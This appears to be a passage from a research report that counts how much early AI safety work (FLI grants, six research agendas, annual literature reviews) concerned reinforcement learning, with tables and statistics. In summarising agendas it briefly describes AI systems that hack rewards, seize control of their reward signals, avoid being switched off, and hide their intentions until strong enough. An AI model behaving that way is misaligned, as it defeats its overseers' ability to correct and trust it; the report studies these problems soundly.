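| Platzer | Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems | Vehicle and robot controllers | No | No | No |
| Rossi | Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems | Groups of people and machines | No | No | No? |
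| Rubinstein | Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems | Predictors | No | No | No |
| Russell | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | System that infers a person's reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sotala | Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning | Learned systems in general | Yes | No | No |
| Steunebrink | Experience-based AI | Learned systems in general | No | No | No |
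| Veloso | Explanations for Complex AI Systems | Service robots | No | No | No |
| Weld | Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning | Planning agents | Yes | No? | Yes |
| Weller | Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents | Programs that monitor other programs | No | No | No |
| Wellman | Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System | Trading programs | No | No | Yes? |
| Ziebart | Towards Safer Inductive Learning | Predictors | No | No | No |

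The other 13 awards get a no in every column because they study no particular kind of AI system:

- Nick Bostrom's policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge;
- forecasts and research priorities (Seth Baum, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Katja Grace and Bart Selman);
- law, weapons policy, economics and professional ethics (Peter Asaro, Heather Roff, Michael Webb and Michael Wooldridge);
- workshops, training and a summit (Anna Salamon, Jacob Steinhardt, Moshe Vardi and Wendell Wallach).

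Selman's grant is the least obvious of these. He is a computer scientist and proposed to use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, but his aim was to forecast whether and how fast AI could surpass human level.

Five awards meet the keyword definition, one meets the strict definition and eight meet the broad one. Reversing all the doubtful codes in one direction would lower the strict count to 0 and the broad count to 6, and reversing them in the other would raise the counts to 4 and 11.

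Manuela Veloso's service robots and Platzer's vehicles are coded "no" in the broad column because the descriptions mention no reward or utility that these systems pursue, and the projects were about explaining a robot's decisions and proving a controller safe. Both systems do choose actions over time, as the cleaning robot did. Counting every system that acts would add both, and probably Adrian Weller's policing programs. The broad count would then be 11 of 37, or 30%.

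### What the keyword catches and misses

Kaj Sotala's project is the clearest false hit. He wanted to find out whether AI systems could learn concepts the way people do, mainly by deep learning. Reinforcement learning comes up at the end of the abstract, where he plans to look at how far it "affects the development of our concepts and values". The learners in that sentence are human, so the project is not safety research on RL agents by any definition.

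The other four hits are about agents of some kind, but only David Parkes's award passes the strict test, and it is a borderline case. Parkes proposed to apply mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested participants produce a good overall result, to AI systems "built through reinforcement learning", which is why the award counts as strict. One of his two concrete problems is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. This problem does not meet the strict count's requirement that actions change later situations, because the learner's choices do not affect its later options. His second problem, learning to act in Markov environments, meets that requirement but includes planners as well as learners.

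Daniel Weld wanted planning algorithms to respect social norms, because a system that pursues its utility may cause harmful side effects, as in the example of the robot that breaks a vase. He mentions RL twice in his abstract, each time together with planning. His question would be the same for a robot that was given the full table of transitions and never learned anything, so RL is only one of the settings he had in mind.

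Thomas Dietterich's project was split evenly between supervised learning and RL. He studied "unknown unknowns", the parts of the world that a system's designers did not think of. For supervised learning, he planned to extend conformal prediction, a technique that attaches a statistical guarantee to a set of possible answers. For RL, he planned algorithms that minimise the risk from whatever the agent's model leaves out. The lay summary mostly describes a system that plans a sequence of actions, avoiding unsafe outcomes first and maximising utility second. The project qualifies for the broad count but not the strict count, because the codebook allows one object per project and RL agents are not the main one here.

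Stuart Russell's award is for the work that became cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The grant abstract describes the core of the approach as a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of IRL. The award gets the same codes as the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

The most instructive project that a keyword search misses is Owain Evans's at Oxford. He wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices without assuming that they choose well. Suppose a driver takes a 30-minute route when a 20-minute one exists. An algorithm that assumes she plans perfectly must conclude that something about the slower route is worth ten minutes to her. Evans wanted algorithms that could also conclude that she hadn't found the quicker route or was procrastinating. This is inverse RL, but the phrase doesn't appear in his title, summary or abstract. A year later, FLI listed an online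 textbook by Evans among the round's results, intended to communicate "the idea of IRL" and "our approach to IRL". FLI's announcement had also grouped his project with Russell's at Berkeley, describing both as techniques for learning what people prefer by observing them. A keyword search finds Russell's project but not Evans's because Evans described the method without naming it.

The search misses three more awards that belong in the broad count. Benja Fallenstein's, at MIRI, was for simplified models of agents, including "corrigible" agents, which accept correction. Michael Wellman studied trading programs that compete for profit in simulated markets. These fit the definition of a reward-driven decision-maker, though few people would associate a project on financial stability with RL. Seth Herd's award might belong in the strict count. He planned to test a neural model of how the brain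 directs behaviour from innate motivations and learned goals, and to see whether its motivations drifted as it learned. A system that learns from built-in motivations is very close to an RL agent, but the abstract does not mention reward.

The keyword finds four of the eight broad awards and adds one false hit, which raises its total to five and hides part of the undercount. Its sensitivity for the broad count is 0.5 and its specificity is 28/29 (about 0.97). It does worse on the strict count, because only one of its five hits is strict. These rates come from short abstracts written in 2015 for reviewers from several disciplines. The keyword would probably do better on conference papers, whose authors have more reason to name the standard method.

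### Shares by awards and by dollars

The estimate of the dollar share uses exact amounts for nine awards. The announcement lists a $1,500,000 centre grant to Bostrom and four awards for events and training that total $448,807. Russell's award was $342,727, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* page. Dietterich's was $200,000, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016), and Grace's was $49,310, according to her *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015). Sotala's was $20,000. These nine awards total $2.56 million, and the estimate divides the remaining $4.44 million equally among the other 28, at about $158,500 each.

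| Count | Share of all 37 awards | Share of 24 technical awards | Share of $7 million | Share of dollars without Bostrom's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 5 (14%) | 5 (21%) | 13% | 16% |
| Strict | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) | 2% | 3% |
| Broad | 8 (22%) | 8 (33%) | 21% | 27% |

Technical awards got about 56% of the money on this estimate, slightly more than the half FLI had expected to go to computer science. Reinforcement learning's share of the technical money is 23% by the keyword count, 4% by the strict count and 38% by the broad count. The broad share is higher than the 33% by number of awards because Russell's and Dietterich's grants were larger than average.

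The equal division is crude, and it sets six of the eight broad awards at the average. The broad share of the $7 million would be 15% if those six were each half the average, and 28% if they were each one and a half times the average. The strict figure is even less reliable, because it is based only on Parkes's award.

A few large awards strongly affect these numbers. Russell's grant makes up 39% of the keyword dollars, and excluding it lowers the keyword share of funding from 13% to 8%. Bostrom's centre received about as much as all eight broad awards together. It is marked "no" in every column because it was a policy centre, and excluding it raises the broad share from 21% to 27%.

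The code for the centre may be wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Orseau, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and FLI lists that paper among the results of the round. The only clearly strict paper on the list may therefore have come out of the policy award. Counting the whole centre as strict would raise the strict share of dollars from 2% to 24%, which is far too high, but counting it as zero is also slightly wrong. A single code fits large grants to centres badly because they cover many people.

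The size of a grant is only a rough measure of how much research it funded, in part because some budgets were negotiated. Open Philanthropy reported that one of its staff helped design the final budgets of some of the grants, partly to fit the call's three-year limit.

### From proposals to publications

FLI's page for the round includes a selection of 43 publications. Only *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has the phrase "reinforcement learning" in its title, so the keyword share by title is 2%. The strict share is also 2%, but the one paper it counts is *Safely Interruptible Agents*, whose title lacks the phrase.

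The broad count, made mostly from the titles and so less secure than the count of awards, is 11 of 43, or 26%. It consists of the two papers just named and nine others:

- two by Evans and colleagues on learning the preferences of people who plan imperfectly;
- one by Bai and Russell on searching for good actions in Markov problems;
- one by Liu and colleagues on robots that infer a human partner's goal;
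- one by Leike and colleagues on agents that learn to predict one another;
- one by Critch on cooperation between agents with limited computing power;
- one by Taylor on "quantilizers", agents that pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best;
- one by Tossou and Dimitrakakis on bandits that protect private data;
- one by Wellman and Rajan on the ethics of trading agents.

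The broad share, at 26%, is near the 22% for awards, but topics shifted considerably in both directions between proposals and papers. Fallenstein's project proposal was mainly about agents, while three of the listed MIRI papers by Garrabrant and colleagues, including *Logical Induction*, are about logical uncertainty and prediction and count as neither strict nor broad. Dietterich proposed work on both supervised learning and RL, but the listed paper from his group is about detecting anomalies. Weld's group has no research paper on the list, only an article for a technology news site. In the other direction, *Safely Interruptible Agents* matches no proposal in the table.

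Projects also publish at different rates. Four of the listed papers, all on sampling and counting methods, fit Stefano Ermon's project on reliable probabilistic inference, and at least three fit Russell's, while several awards have no matching papers. Measuring shares by publication count gives more weight to groups that write many short conference papers.

The list has other limits as a corpus. FLI calls it a selection. The grants ran for up to three years, but almost everything on the list dates from 2015 and 2016, so any later turn towards deep RL would be missing. One technical report dates from 2013, two years before the round. Four of the nine papers in the previous section's table are also on this list, so the two sets are not independent samples.

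The awards have the opposite weakness. They record what people intended in the spring of 2015, when deep RL agents had only recently learned to play Atari games and few safety researchers had the equipment or staff to train them. The strict share of 3% is probably a fair picture of what academics outside the large laboratories were proposing then, but it would be a poor estimate for 2017 or 2018.

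### The 2018 round

When FLI announced the first awards, it planned to put the remaining $4 million into whichever areas proved most promising. FLI held its second round in 2018. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000, mainly to run a call for technical research on risks from advanced AI.

Limiting a call to technical research raises the RL share even if researchers' interests stay the same. If FLI had limited the 2015 round in the same way and still made the same 24 technical awards, the broad share by number would have been 33% instead of 22%. Comparisons of the two rounds should therefore use only the technical awards from each.

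Applicants in 2018 had also read *Concrete Problems* and seen agents learn from human preferences, and a call about advanced AI encourages applicants to frame their proposals in those terms. A rise in the reinforcement-learning share between the 2015 and 2018 rounds could therefore come from the narrower call, a real change in the field, or proposals that adopted the current vocabulary. Coding proposals by their object of study should help with the last of these. FLI funding is also linked to a 2020 paper on the paradigms of AI research, which belongs with the bibliometric studies.

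### General support

Open Philanthropy was another important funder of AI safety in this period, but much of its money is hard to code. Its $1,186,000 contribution to FLI's 2015 round, about a sixth of the round's total, paid for research projects with written descriptions. Adding Open Philanthropy's grants to FLI's awards without subtracting this sum would count it twice.

It is also unclear which projects Open Philanthropy's money funded. One method credits it with a sixth of every award, and another credits it with the projects that FLI would have turned down without the extra money. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) has a section on the projects for which the organisation was responsible, which is closer to the second method. The two methods could give quite different RL shares, since the projects that depended on the extra money may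 not resemble the average project.

A general-support grant pays for an organisation's work as a whole, and the recipient decides how to spend it. Open Philanthropy lists such grants to FLI of $100,000 for 2017, $250,000 for 2018 and $100,000 for 2019. FLI mostly did outreach and grant-making, so this $450,000 cannot be assigned to a research topic. The general-support label is also unreliable, because the $100,000 that was mainly for running a call for proposals was formally general support too.

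Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI, MIRI and CHAI raise the same difficulty for research organisations. OpenAI's researchers wrote or co-wrote three of the nine papers in the previous section. One meets the strict definition, one meets only the broad definition, and one meets neither. A grant to OpenAI as a whole could have paid for any of the three, or for work unrelated to safety. MIRI's researchers worked on idealised agents, which meet the broad definition, and on logical uncertainty, which does not. CHAI looks easier to classify because its best-known work was on robots that infer what people want, but a university centre also supports doctoral students who choose their own topics.

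One way to handle a grant that isn't tied to a specific project is to leave it out, so that the share covers project money only. Another is to divide it according to the recipient's publications, so that if a third of a group's papers are strict, a third of the grant counts as strict. This assumes that every paper costs the same, and the list of papers may include work that other funders paid for. It also works badly for a group that publishes little, since a single paper can change the result completely.

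The third way is to calculate the lowest and highest possible shares. Let P be the project money, s the RL share of it, and G the general support. If none of the general support goes to RL, the share is sP / (P + G). If all of it does, the share is (sP + G) / (P + G). The gap between them is G / (P + G), the fraction of all the money that is general support, so coding the projects more accurately does not narrow it.

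FLI's case shows how much general support can change the result. If Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 for the 2015 round had the same broad share as the round as a whole, the share is 21% without the $450,000 of general support. Including that money gives a range of 15% to 43%, depending on whether none or all of it counts as reinforcement learning. The lower limit is the sensible choice here, since FLI did not use the money to study agents.

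Research institutes' spending is harder to classify by common sense. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each spent about $1 million a year in 2015. At that rate, they would have spent $6 million between them over the three years of the FLI round, compared with FLI's $7 million. The broad share is 21% for the FLI money alone, but for the combined $13 million it could be anywhere from 11% to 58%, depending on how much of the institutes' spending counts. MIRI worked on idealised agents and the Future of Humanity Institute did a lot of philosophy and strategy. Those facts would narrow the range, but using them means judging whole organisations, which is less reliable than coding single projects.

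The problem gets worse as general-support grants get larger. If a funder made $10 million of project grants, a fifth of it broad, the broad share would be 20%. If it then gave a single laboratory $30 million of general support, the broad share could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending almost entirely on what one believes about that laboratory's work. A dollar share for all of Open Philanthropy's safety grants has this weakness, so the defensible figure is a share calculated from project grants alone, published with the amount of general support it leaves out.

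## Research agendas

A research agenda lists the problems its authors want others to work on, so those problems are easy to count. The six agendas below date from December 2014 to November 2018. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mostly gathers references instead of proposing problems, so it belongs with the literature reviews.

Each problem gets one of four codes, depending on whether the authors state it for:

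- RL agents only;
- sequential decision-makers, meaning any system that chooses actions over time to reach a goal;
- any learning system;
- no particular kind of system.

The first code corresponds to the codebook's strict count, and the first two together to the broad count. The code depends on how the authors define the problem, not on their examples or proposed experiments. If the definition names no kind of system, the code follows the scope the authors give their whole list. No second reader has checked these codes either.

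### *Concrete Problems* by example and by definition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The objective may be wrong, which leads to negative side effects or reward hacking. It may be right but impractical to check often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or the objective may be fine, but the system may behave harmfully while learning it, through unsafe exploration or a change in its surroundings (distributional shift).

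"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot knocks over a vase because that is faster, and turns off its vision so that it sees no mess. It can't ask people about every object it finds, so it may throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers. It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket, and it uses harsh cleaning methods from a factory floor in an office. Amodei and colleagues call this robot an RL agent, so a reader who classifies the problems by this example gets an RL share of 5 out of 5.

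The definitions give a different answer, because negative side effects arise when the objective covers one task in an environment and ignores the rest, whether or not the system learns anything. On the six-square floor from the first section, the straight route earned 8 and broke the vase, while the detour earned 6. Suppose the robot also loses 5 for every object that ends up different from how it started. It loses 5 for removing the dirt on either route and another 5 for breaking the vase on the straight route, so the straight route scores 8 − 10 = −2 and the detour scores 6 − 5 = 1. A robot that had the full table of transitions, and so had nothing to learn, would do the same calculation and take the detour.

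Amodei and colleagues discuss penalizing a robot for changes to its environment. The main flaw is that the robot will also resist changes that other people make. If a housemate takes the vase away to wash it, the robot loses 5 points unless it stops her. Penalizing only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing removes that incentive, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. They give no example of side effects from a system that only makes predictions, so the problem is classified here as one about sequential decision-makers.

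Reward hacking can occur in any learning system whose objective has an easy solution that satisfies its letter but not its spirit. Two of the examples are not RL agents in the usual sense. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs, was supposed to produce a circuit that keeps time but instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. An advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still, until its click counts are a poor measure of which ads are useful.

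Most of the discussion of scalable oversight is about semi-supervised RL, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts. But Amodei and colleagues also describe distant supervision, where a person gives rough information about a system's outputs as a whole instead of marking each one. For example, a person training a program to label parts of speech might tell it that sentences contain at least one noun on average. Researchers had already used distant supervision for predictors, and Amodei and colleagues wanted someone to extend it to agents. The code for scalable oversight is again "any learning system".

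Safe exploration is the only one of the five whose definition mentions RL agents. A supervised learner receives its examples from someone else, so it has no dangerous actions to try.

Distributional shift is the clearest example of a problem that can arise without an agent. Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognisers that, after training on clean recordings, do badly on noisy ones and give their wrong answers with high confidence. If 90% of the original recordings are clean, and the recogniser gets 5% of the clean ones and 40% of the noisy ones wrong, its measured error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. In a café where half the recordings are noisy, its error rate would be 22.5%.

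Importance weighting, one of the methods Amodei and colleagues review, can recover the 22.5% figure from the original data. Each recording gets a weight p\*(x) / p₀(x), the probability of such an input in use divided by its probability in training. Clean recordings get 0.5 / 0.9 and noisy ones 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which gives 2.5% from clean recordings plus 20% from noisy ones. The calculation involves no actions or reward, but it assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, and Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody can test this.

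| Problem | Definition applies to | Version outside RL | First experiment proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Sequential decision-makers | None given | An agent moves a block past vases |
| Reward hacking | Any learning system | Evolved circuit, ad placement | An RL agent can distort its own perception |
| Scalable oversight | Any learning system | Distant supervision | An RL agent sees its reward in 10% of episodes |
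| Safe exploration | RL agents only | None given | RL agents face avoidable catastrophes in toy environments |
| Distributional shift | Any learning system | Speech recognition, classifiers | A speech recogniser reports when it is unsure |

*Concrete Problems* describes five research problems. All five count as RL when classified by their examples, four by their proposed experiments, and one by its definition. A broader reading of the definitions raises that last count to two.

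The strict count may be too low. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "some of our research problems only make sense in the context of RL", without saying which. The plural suggests at least one problem besides safe exploration, most likely side effects. Reward hacking is another candidate, since most of the discussion of it is about agents. The strict share could be as high as 3 of 5. It is unlikely to be higher, because they describe scalable oversight and distributional shift as problems that become more complex in an RL setting, which implies that both also exist outside it.

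*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) is evidence for the lower figure. It restates all five problems for systems produced by repeated variation and selection, with a fitness function in place of a reward. Many of these systems are robots, however, so the paper is better evidence that the problems extend beyond RL than that they extend beyond agents.

Summaries of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) tend to keep its example of a cleaning robot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), for instance, introduces the problems through the robot and its mop. Someone who knows the agenda only from such summaries could reasonably believe that it was entirely about RL agents.

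### The other five agendas

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) described the kind of research that more than 8,000 people had supported in an open letter. It first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, so this report counts it as a 2015 agenda. Its technical part uses the same four headings as FLI's call for proposals (verification, validity, security and control) for both the short term and the long term, giving eight problems.

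Seven of the eight topics are about AI systems of any kind. The exception is long-term control, which is about sequential decision-makers. Russell and colleagues worry that a system choosing the best actions for its task will avoid anything that stops it, including being switched off. They illustrate short-term validity with the same textbook vacuum robot as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but a tax program could also meet its formal requirements and still have unwanted effects.

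The section on long-term validity includes one specific worry about RL, that very capable agents may seize control of their reward signals. It also covers how learned concepts generalise, how agents should decide with limited computing power, and how a system could infer people's preferences, for instance by inverse RL. Counting these as four problems instead of one brings the total from 8 to 11. The strict share then rises from 0 of 8 to 1 of 11, and the broad share from 1 of 8 to 4 of 11.

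Russell and colleagues also list nine topics in economics, law and ethics, such as job forecasts and liability for driverless cars. Including them would lower the broad share to 1 of 17. The line between these topics and the technical problems is not fixed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the law and ethics topics as relevant to one of its concerns, how several parties can delegate to AI systems.

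Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wrote MIRI's first agenda. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it appeared in December 2014 under another title, and MIRI renamed it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda. It has six topics:

- how an agent that is part of the world should model the world;
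- how it should decide;
- how to reason about logical facts that one has not had time to work out;
- how to reason about agents smarter than oneself;
- how to build agents that accept correction;
- how to build agents that learn what to value.

The third topic is about reasoners, so it gets the code "no particular system". The fourth gets the same code for consistency with Kumar's grant in the FLI round, but it is a close call. The other four are about sequential decision-makers.

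None of the six agendas is only about RL agents, and they discuss RL mainly as a model to criticise. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a standard measure of intelligence that scores an agent by the reward it collects through its observations. They argue that a high scorer would probably seize control of its own observations instead of changing the world as the designers wanted. They add that punishing the agent for trying would only teach it to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed.

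*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) is MIRI's second agenda. It states each of its eight problems as a question, which makes it the easiest agenda to code. Only one problem, informed oversight, is specific to RL. The problem is how to train an RL system to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance.

Three questions are about learning systems in general: how to make a classifier flag ambiguous cases, how to imitate people well, and how to learn concepts that leave out extreme examples. The other four are about systems with goals: how to tie goals to the state of the world instead of to sensor readings, how to limit side effects, how to stop once a goal is achieved well enough, and how to remove incentives to deceive or to compete for resources.

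The motive here is closer to RL than the example is, the reverse of *Concrete Problems*. For the first question, Taylor and colleagues retell the story of an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny from cloudy photographs. The example is an image classifier, but the motive is to build systems that can learn human values, and they mention RL as one way to do that. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a post that introduced the agenda, also presents the first three questions as work on "act-based agents", hypothetical systems guided by their users' short-term preferences. Coding by this motive would raise the broad count from 5 of the 8 questions to 7.

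The shortest list is from DeepMind. In September 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system the right objective, robustness means keeping it safe when conditions change or someone attacks it, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it in operation. Ortega and Maini meant these categories to cover research in general, so all three get the label "no particular system". A year earlier, DeepMind's gridworld paper had distinguished specification from robustness in RL terms, by whether the observed reward matched the performance function.

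*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a single approach and listed the obstacles to it. An RL agent would train on a learned model of what people want, as Christiano and colleagues had tried with games and simulated robots. For tasks whose results people can't judge unaided, such as writing a long novel, agents trained in the same way on easier tasks would help them judge, for instance by summarising the plot.

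The five challenges are:

- getting enough feedback;
- keeping the reward model accurate in situations that the agent has not yet visited;
- reward hacking;
- avoiding unacceptable outcomes;
- the gap between the reward model and what the trained agent actually pursues.

Leike and colleagues present all five challenges as problems in training RL agents on a learned reward, so the strict count is 5 of 5. The first two are about the reward model, which is a predictor, so a reader who coded them as prediction problems would count 3 of 5. Reward hacking also appears in *Concrete Problems*, but it has a different code here because this definition describes an agent that gets more reward than intended.

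Leike and colleagues argued that an RL framing was not narrow, because RL could describe nearly every economically valuable task that someone can do on a computer. They defined the alignment problem more generally, as a sequential decision problem with no reward function, and called RL a special case. An agenda that went no further than that definition would count as RL research under a broad definition but not a strict one.

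### The counts

| Agenda | Problems | RL agents only | Sequential decision-makers | Any learning system | No particular system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Russell and colleagues (2015) | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Taylor and colleagues (2016) | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepMind's post (2018) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
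| Leike and colleagues (2018) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 12 |

The strict share is 7 of 35 (20%) and the broad share is 17 of 35 (49%). Without the 2018 reward-modelling agenda, the strict share falls to 2 of 30 (7%) and the broad share to 12 of 30 (40%).

The totals also depend on how finely each group divided its subject. One DeepMind category, such as robustness, could contain several of the problems in *Concrete Problems* but counts the same as any one of them. Leike and colleagues discuss five ways to establish trust in a trained agent, including interpretability and formal verification, and most of these would apply to any learned system. Adding the five to the list of problems would halve that agenda's strict share.

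### Plans and what came of them

An agenda is good evidence of what its authors thought worth doing, and sometimes of what they expected AI to become. Soares and Fallenstein had no design for an advanced system to study, so they looked for problems that almost any such system would face. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) gives the premise of the second agenda, that future systems may have a lot in common with present-day machine learning. Amodei and colleagues cited the growing promise of RL as a reason to work on accidents. The RL shares of these agendas therefore differ partly because their authors had different expectations about future technology.

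An agenda is weaker evidence of how much work existed on each problem. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately left out crowded topics such as program verification, which they considered crucial but which an active community was already studying. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, included safe exploration even though it was arguably the most studied of their five problems. It is also the only one coded as RL only, so the RL share of existing papers on the five was probably well above 20%.

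An agenda also does not show whether the research continued. Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, reports that MIRI cancelled its second agenda when Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left. The wiki is a weak source, but if it is right, a count of agendas includes eight problems that MIRI soon stopped pursuing as a programme.

*Concrete Problems* had more visible results, some of which extended beyond RL agents. For scalable oversight, it suggested that an agent might learn Atari games from a small number of direct rewards. A year later, Christiano and colleagues did much the same with human judgments, and by 2019 Ziegler and colleagues were using a similar method on language models. The language-model experiments support coding scalable oversight as a problem for any learning system, although a reader in 2017 would have seen only the RL version.

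### Did the later agendas lean more on RL?

None of the 14 problems in the two agendas from 2014 and 2015 is stated only for RL agents, compared with 7 of the 21 (33%) in the four agendas from 2016 to 2018. The broad share rises from 5 of 14 (36%) to 12 of 21 (57%). If the 35 problems were independent, the strict difference would look convincing, because the chance that all 7 RL-only problems would fall among the later 21 is C(21, 7) / C(35, 7), or about 1.7%, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

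Five of the seven problems come from one paper about an RL method, so the problems are not independent. Without that paper, the strict comparison is 0 of 14 against 2 of 16, and the same calculation gives 28%.

A fairer test treats each agenda as one observation and compares the two early agendas with all 15 possible pairs from the six. Three agendas have a strict share of zero (the two early ones and DeepMind's post), so both agendas have a strict share of zero in 3 of the 15 pairs, or 20%. For the broad share, 7 of the 15 pairs, or 47%, have an average as low as that of the two early agendas or lower. Even if both early agendas had scored below all the later ones, the probability of a random pair scoring as low would have been 1 in 15, or 6.7%, so six documents split this way can't meet the usual 5% standard.

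The six agendas are also not fully independent. Taylor and colleagues say that their ambiguity problem poses the same technical challenge as distributional shift in *Concrete Problems*, and that conversations with Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, inspired some of their topics. Leike and colleagues name the other five agendas among the work they build on. Later overviews also overlap with the six. Mallah (2017), in a map of the field for FLI, acknowledged borrowing heavily from four of them, so adding his list would mostly count the same problems again.

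The sequence is consistent with deep RL becoming the default setting for safety problems after 2015, but equally consistent with one DeepMind group writing an agenda about its own method. Two DeepMind agendas published two months apart in 2018 have strict shares of 0% and 100%, a wider gap than any between the early and late groups.

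## Annual literature reviews

The fullest year-by-year record of published AI safety research from this period is a series of reviews by an author who uses the pseudonym Larks. He wrote one each December from 2016 to 2019, for donors choosing between AI safety organisations. He compared the job to a securities analyst's, since he was judging each organisation's output against its spending. Most of the material is therefore arranged by organisation, with a short assessment of each paper and a note on the budget. The series has almost nothing on 2015, because the first review's coverage starts in December of that year.

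### The rule for counting

The counts below were made for this report and cover only the reviews' entries for MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind. An item counts if Larks discusses it by name under one of these groups' headings and its subject is technical. Larks tagged each item in 2019, and that year's count excludes those he tagged as strategy, politics, forecasting, overview or similar. For earlier years, technical items were separated from the rest by hand on the same basis.

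The coding uses the same codebook as the grants and agendas counts. An agenda or a series of posts gets a single code for its main subject. For example, Leike and colleagues' agenda is coded strict because all its problems were coded strict in the agendas count. The keyword count uses only titles, since Larks gives his own summaries instead of abstracts. Most codes are based on a title and Larks's summary, and no second reader has checked them.

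| Year and group | Strict | Broad only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 MIRI | None | Parametric Bounded Löb; Grain of Truth; Alignment for Advanced ML Systems; Convergent Instrumental Goals; Self-Modification in Rational Agents | Inductive Coherence; Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning; Logical Induction; Defining Human Values |
| 2016 FHI | Safely Interruptible Agents; Off-policy Monte Carlo Agents; Exploration Potential | Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents | None |
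| 2017 MIRI | None | Negotiable Reinforcement Learning; Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework; Functional Decision Theory; Cheating Death in Damascus | Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators; Logical Non-Omniscience |
| 2017 FHI | Trial without Error | None | None |
| 2017 CHAI | None | The Off-Switch Game; Should Robots Be Obedient? | None |
| 2018 MIRI | None | Embedded Agency | Challenges to Capability Amplification; Untrollable Mathematician |
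| 2018 FHI | Active Reinforcement Learning | Indifference Methods; Impossibility of Deducing Preferences; Safe Uses of AI Oracles | None |
| 2018 CHAI | Shared Autonomy | Active Inverse Reward Design; Incomplete Contracting; Inferring Beliefs about Dynamics; Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Video Games; Value Learning; Legible Normativity | Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers; Model Reconstruction |
| 2018 OpenAI | None | AI Safety via Debate | Supervising Strong Learners; Universality and Security Amplification |
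| 2018 DeepMind | AI Safety Gridworlds; Reward Modeling; Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari; Psychlab | Relative Reachability; Specification Gaming Examples; Data Centre Cooling | Specification, Robustness and Assurance |
| 2019 MIRI | Delegative Reinforcement Learning | None | Risks from Learned Optimization |
| 2019 FHI | Generalizing from a Few Environments | Quantilization; Synthesising Human Preferences | None |
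| 2019 CHAI | Learning about Humans for Coordination | Human Biases for Reward Inference; Conservative Agency; Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit; Preferences Implicit in the State of the World | None |
| 2019 DeepMind | Reward Tampering; Rigorous Agent Evaluation | Causal Influence Diagrams for Safety Frameworks; Agent Incentives | None |

Each paper is listed under the year of the review that covered it, so *AI Safety Gridworlds*, from November 2017, appears under 2018. OpenAI has no row for 2019 because Larks tagged all four of its items as politics, forecasting, overview or strategy. Those four do not include Ziegler and colleagues' experiments with language models, so the count omits OpenAI's most consequential safety paper of that year.

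### Shares by year

The brackets give the share and its 95% Wilson interval.

| Year | Technical items | Keyword in title | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13 | 0 (0%; 0–23%) | 3 (23%; 8–50%) | 9 (69%; 42–87%) |
| 2017 | 9 | 2 (22%; 6–55%) | 1 (11%; 2–44%) | 7 (78%; 45–94%) |
| 2018 | 27 | 4 (15%; 6–32%) | 6 (22%; 11–41%) | 20 (74%; 55–87%) |
| 2019 | 14 | 3 (21%; 8–48%) | 5 (36%; 16–61%) | 13 (93%; 69–99%) |
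| All | 63 | 9 (14%; 8–25%) | 15 (24%; 15–36%) | 49 (78%; 66–86%) |

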